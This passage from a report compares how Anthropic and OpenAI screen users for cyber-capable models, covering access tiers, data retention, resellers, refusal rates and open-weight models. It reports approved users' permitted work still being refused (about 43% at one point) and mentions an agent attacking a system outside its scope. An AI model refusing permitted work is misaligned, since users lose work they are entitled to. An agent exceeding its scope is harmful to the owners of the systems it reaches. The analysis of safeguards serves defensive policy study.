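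The companies reply that the lower tiers cover most defensive work and are open to individuals. Anthropic's terms support this better than OpenAI's, because Defense Access includes Mythos, whereas Blue does not loosen the safeguards on OpenAI's newest Astra model. Anthropic also gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their application. OpenAI has offered selected open-source maintainers separate access to a tool that finds, confirms and repairs flaws, along with credits to pay for its models.

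### Data retention and third-party platforms

Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, may not be able to let an AI company keep their data. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form excluded organisations with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store their requests. Anthropic still requires data retention by default, but now makes exceptions for internal use by organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. It plans to let other eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Cyber customers combine zero retention with a separate form of safety processing.

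Retained data helps a provider detect misuse by approved users, but may also describe flaws that nobody has fixed. In October, OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson reports that users feared OpenAI would train models to compete with their businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data to prevent abuse. Security researchers may hesitate to join a programme if they don't know how the provider will use their findings.

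Third-party platforms add another company between the provider and the user. According to Botcrawl, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it restricted access through platforms where it could see less directly who the user was and what the request was for. OpenAI's current terms forbid Daybreak customers from passing access on, but it also runs a partner scheme for security companies that want to build its cyber models into their own services.

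Anthropic gives separate approval for managed services, in which a security firm's staff operate Claude and the customer receives only the finished work. Anthropic is also accepting applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write prompts. Keeping customers from directing the model reduces the risk from an unknown customer, but the security firm still has to establish that the customer owns the system it is examining.

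### Results for approved users

Approval reduces refusals but does not end them. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.5-Cyber failed to complete about 43% of the advanced requests, though its users had passed the checks for the most permissive tier. Researchers had complained of persistent refusals, and GPT-5.6-Cyber reduced the share to 5%. OpenAI says approved users may still encounter system blocks and refusals by the model, for example when a request is too ambiguous. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may block work that a tier allows.

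There is some evidence that permissive models help defenders. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, who says GPT-5.6-Cyber completed some work in less than a day that earlier models had failed to finish in weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Johnson reports that the software's owners patched them. The SpecterOps example is a customer's endorsement on OpenAI's site, and the Firefox work was OpenAI's own, so neither shows what a typical approved team gains.

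Figures on admissions and use are weak evidence of how well the screening works. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 organisations that had joined by April, eight of them banks or investment firms, and says that smaller security companies received grants. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, but this measures how much text the models processed, not how many flaws were repaired. To judge the screening, researchers would need to know how many approved users misused their access and how many genuine defenders failed the checks.

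### Models outside any programme

No provider can verify the users of a model that anyone can download and run privately. Moussouris argued in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. On this view, verification delays honest people while attackers use other models. The print-server attack shows that attackers can already do serious damage with a cheap open-weight model.

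OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accepts that advanced offensive capabilities will spread, but argues that defenders have a limited period in which to strengthen their systems first. Verified access could help by giving defenders stronger models before attackers have equivalents, but only if they are admitted quickly. Anthropic's two-week target for reviewing Red Team applications would use up part of that period, and the company says high demand is making reviews take longer.

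Defenders also need protections that work whatever model an attacker uses. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* argues that model guardrails were never the main defensive control. He recommends monitoring agents inside an organisation's systems, limiting what they can reach, and dividing the network so that one break-in cannot spread everywhere. These measures also limit the damage when an approved user's agent attacks a system outside its scope.
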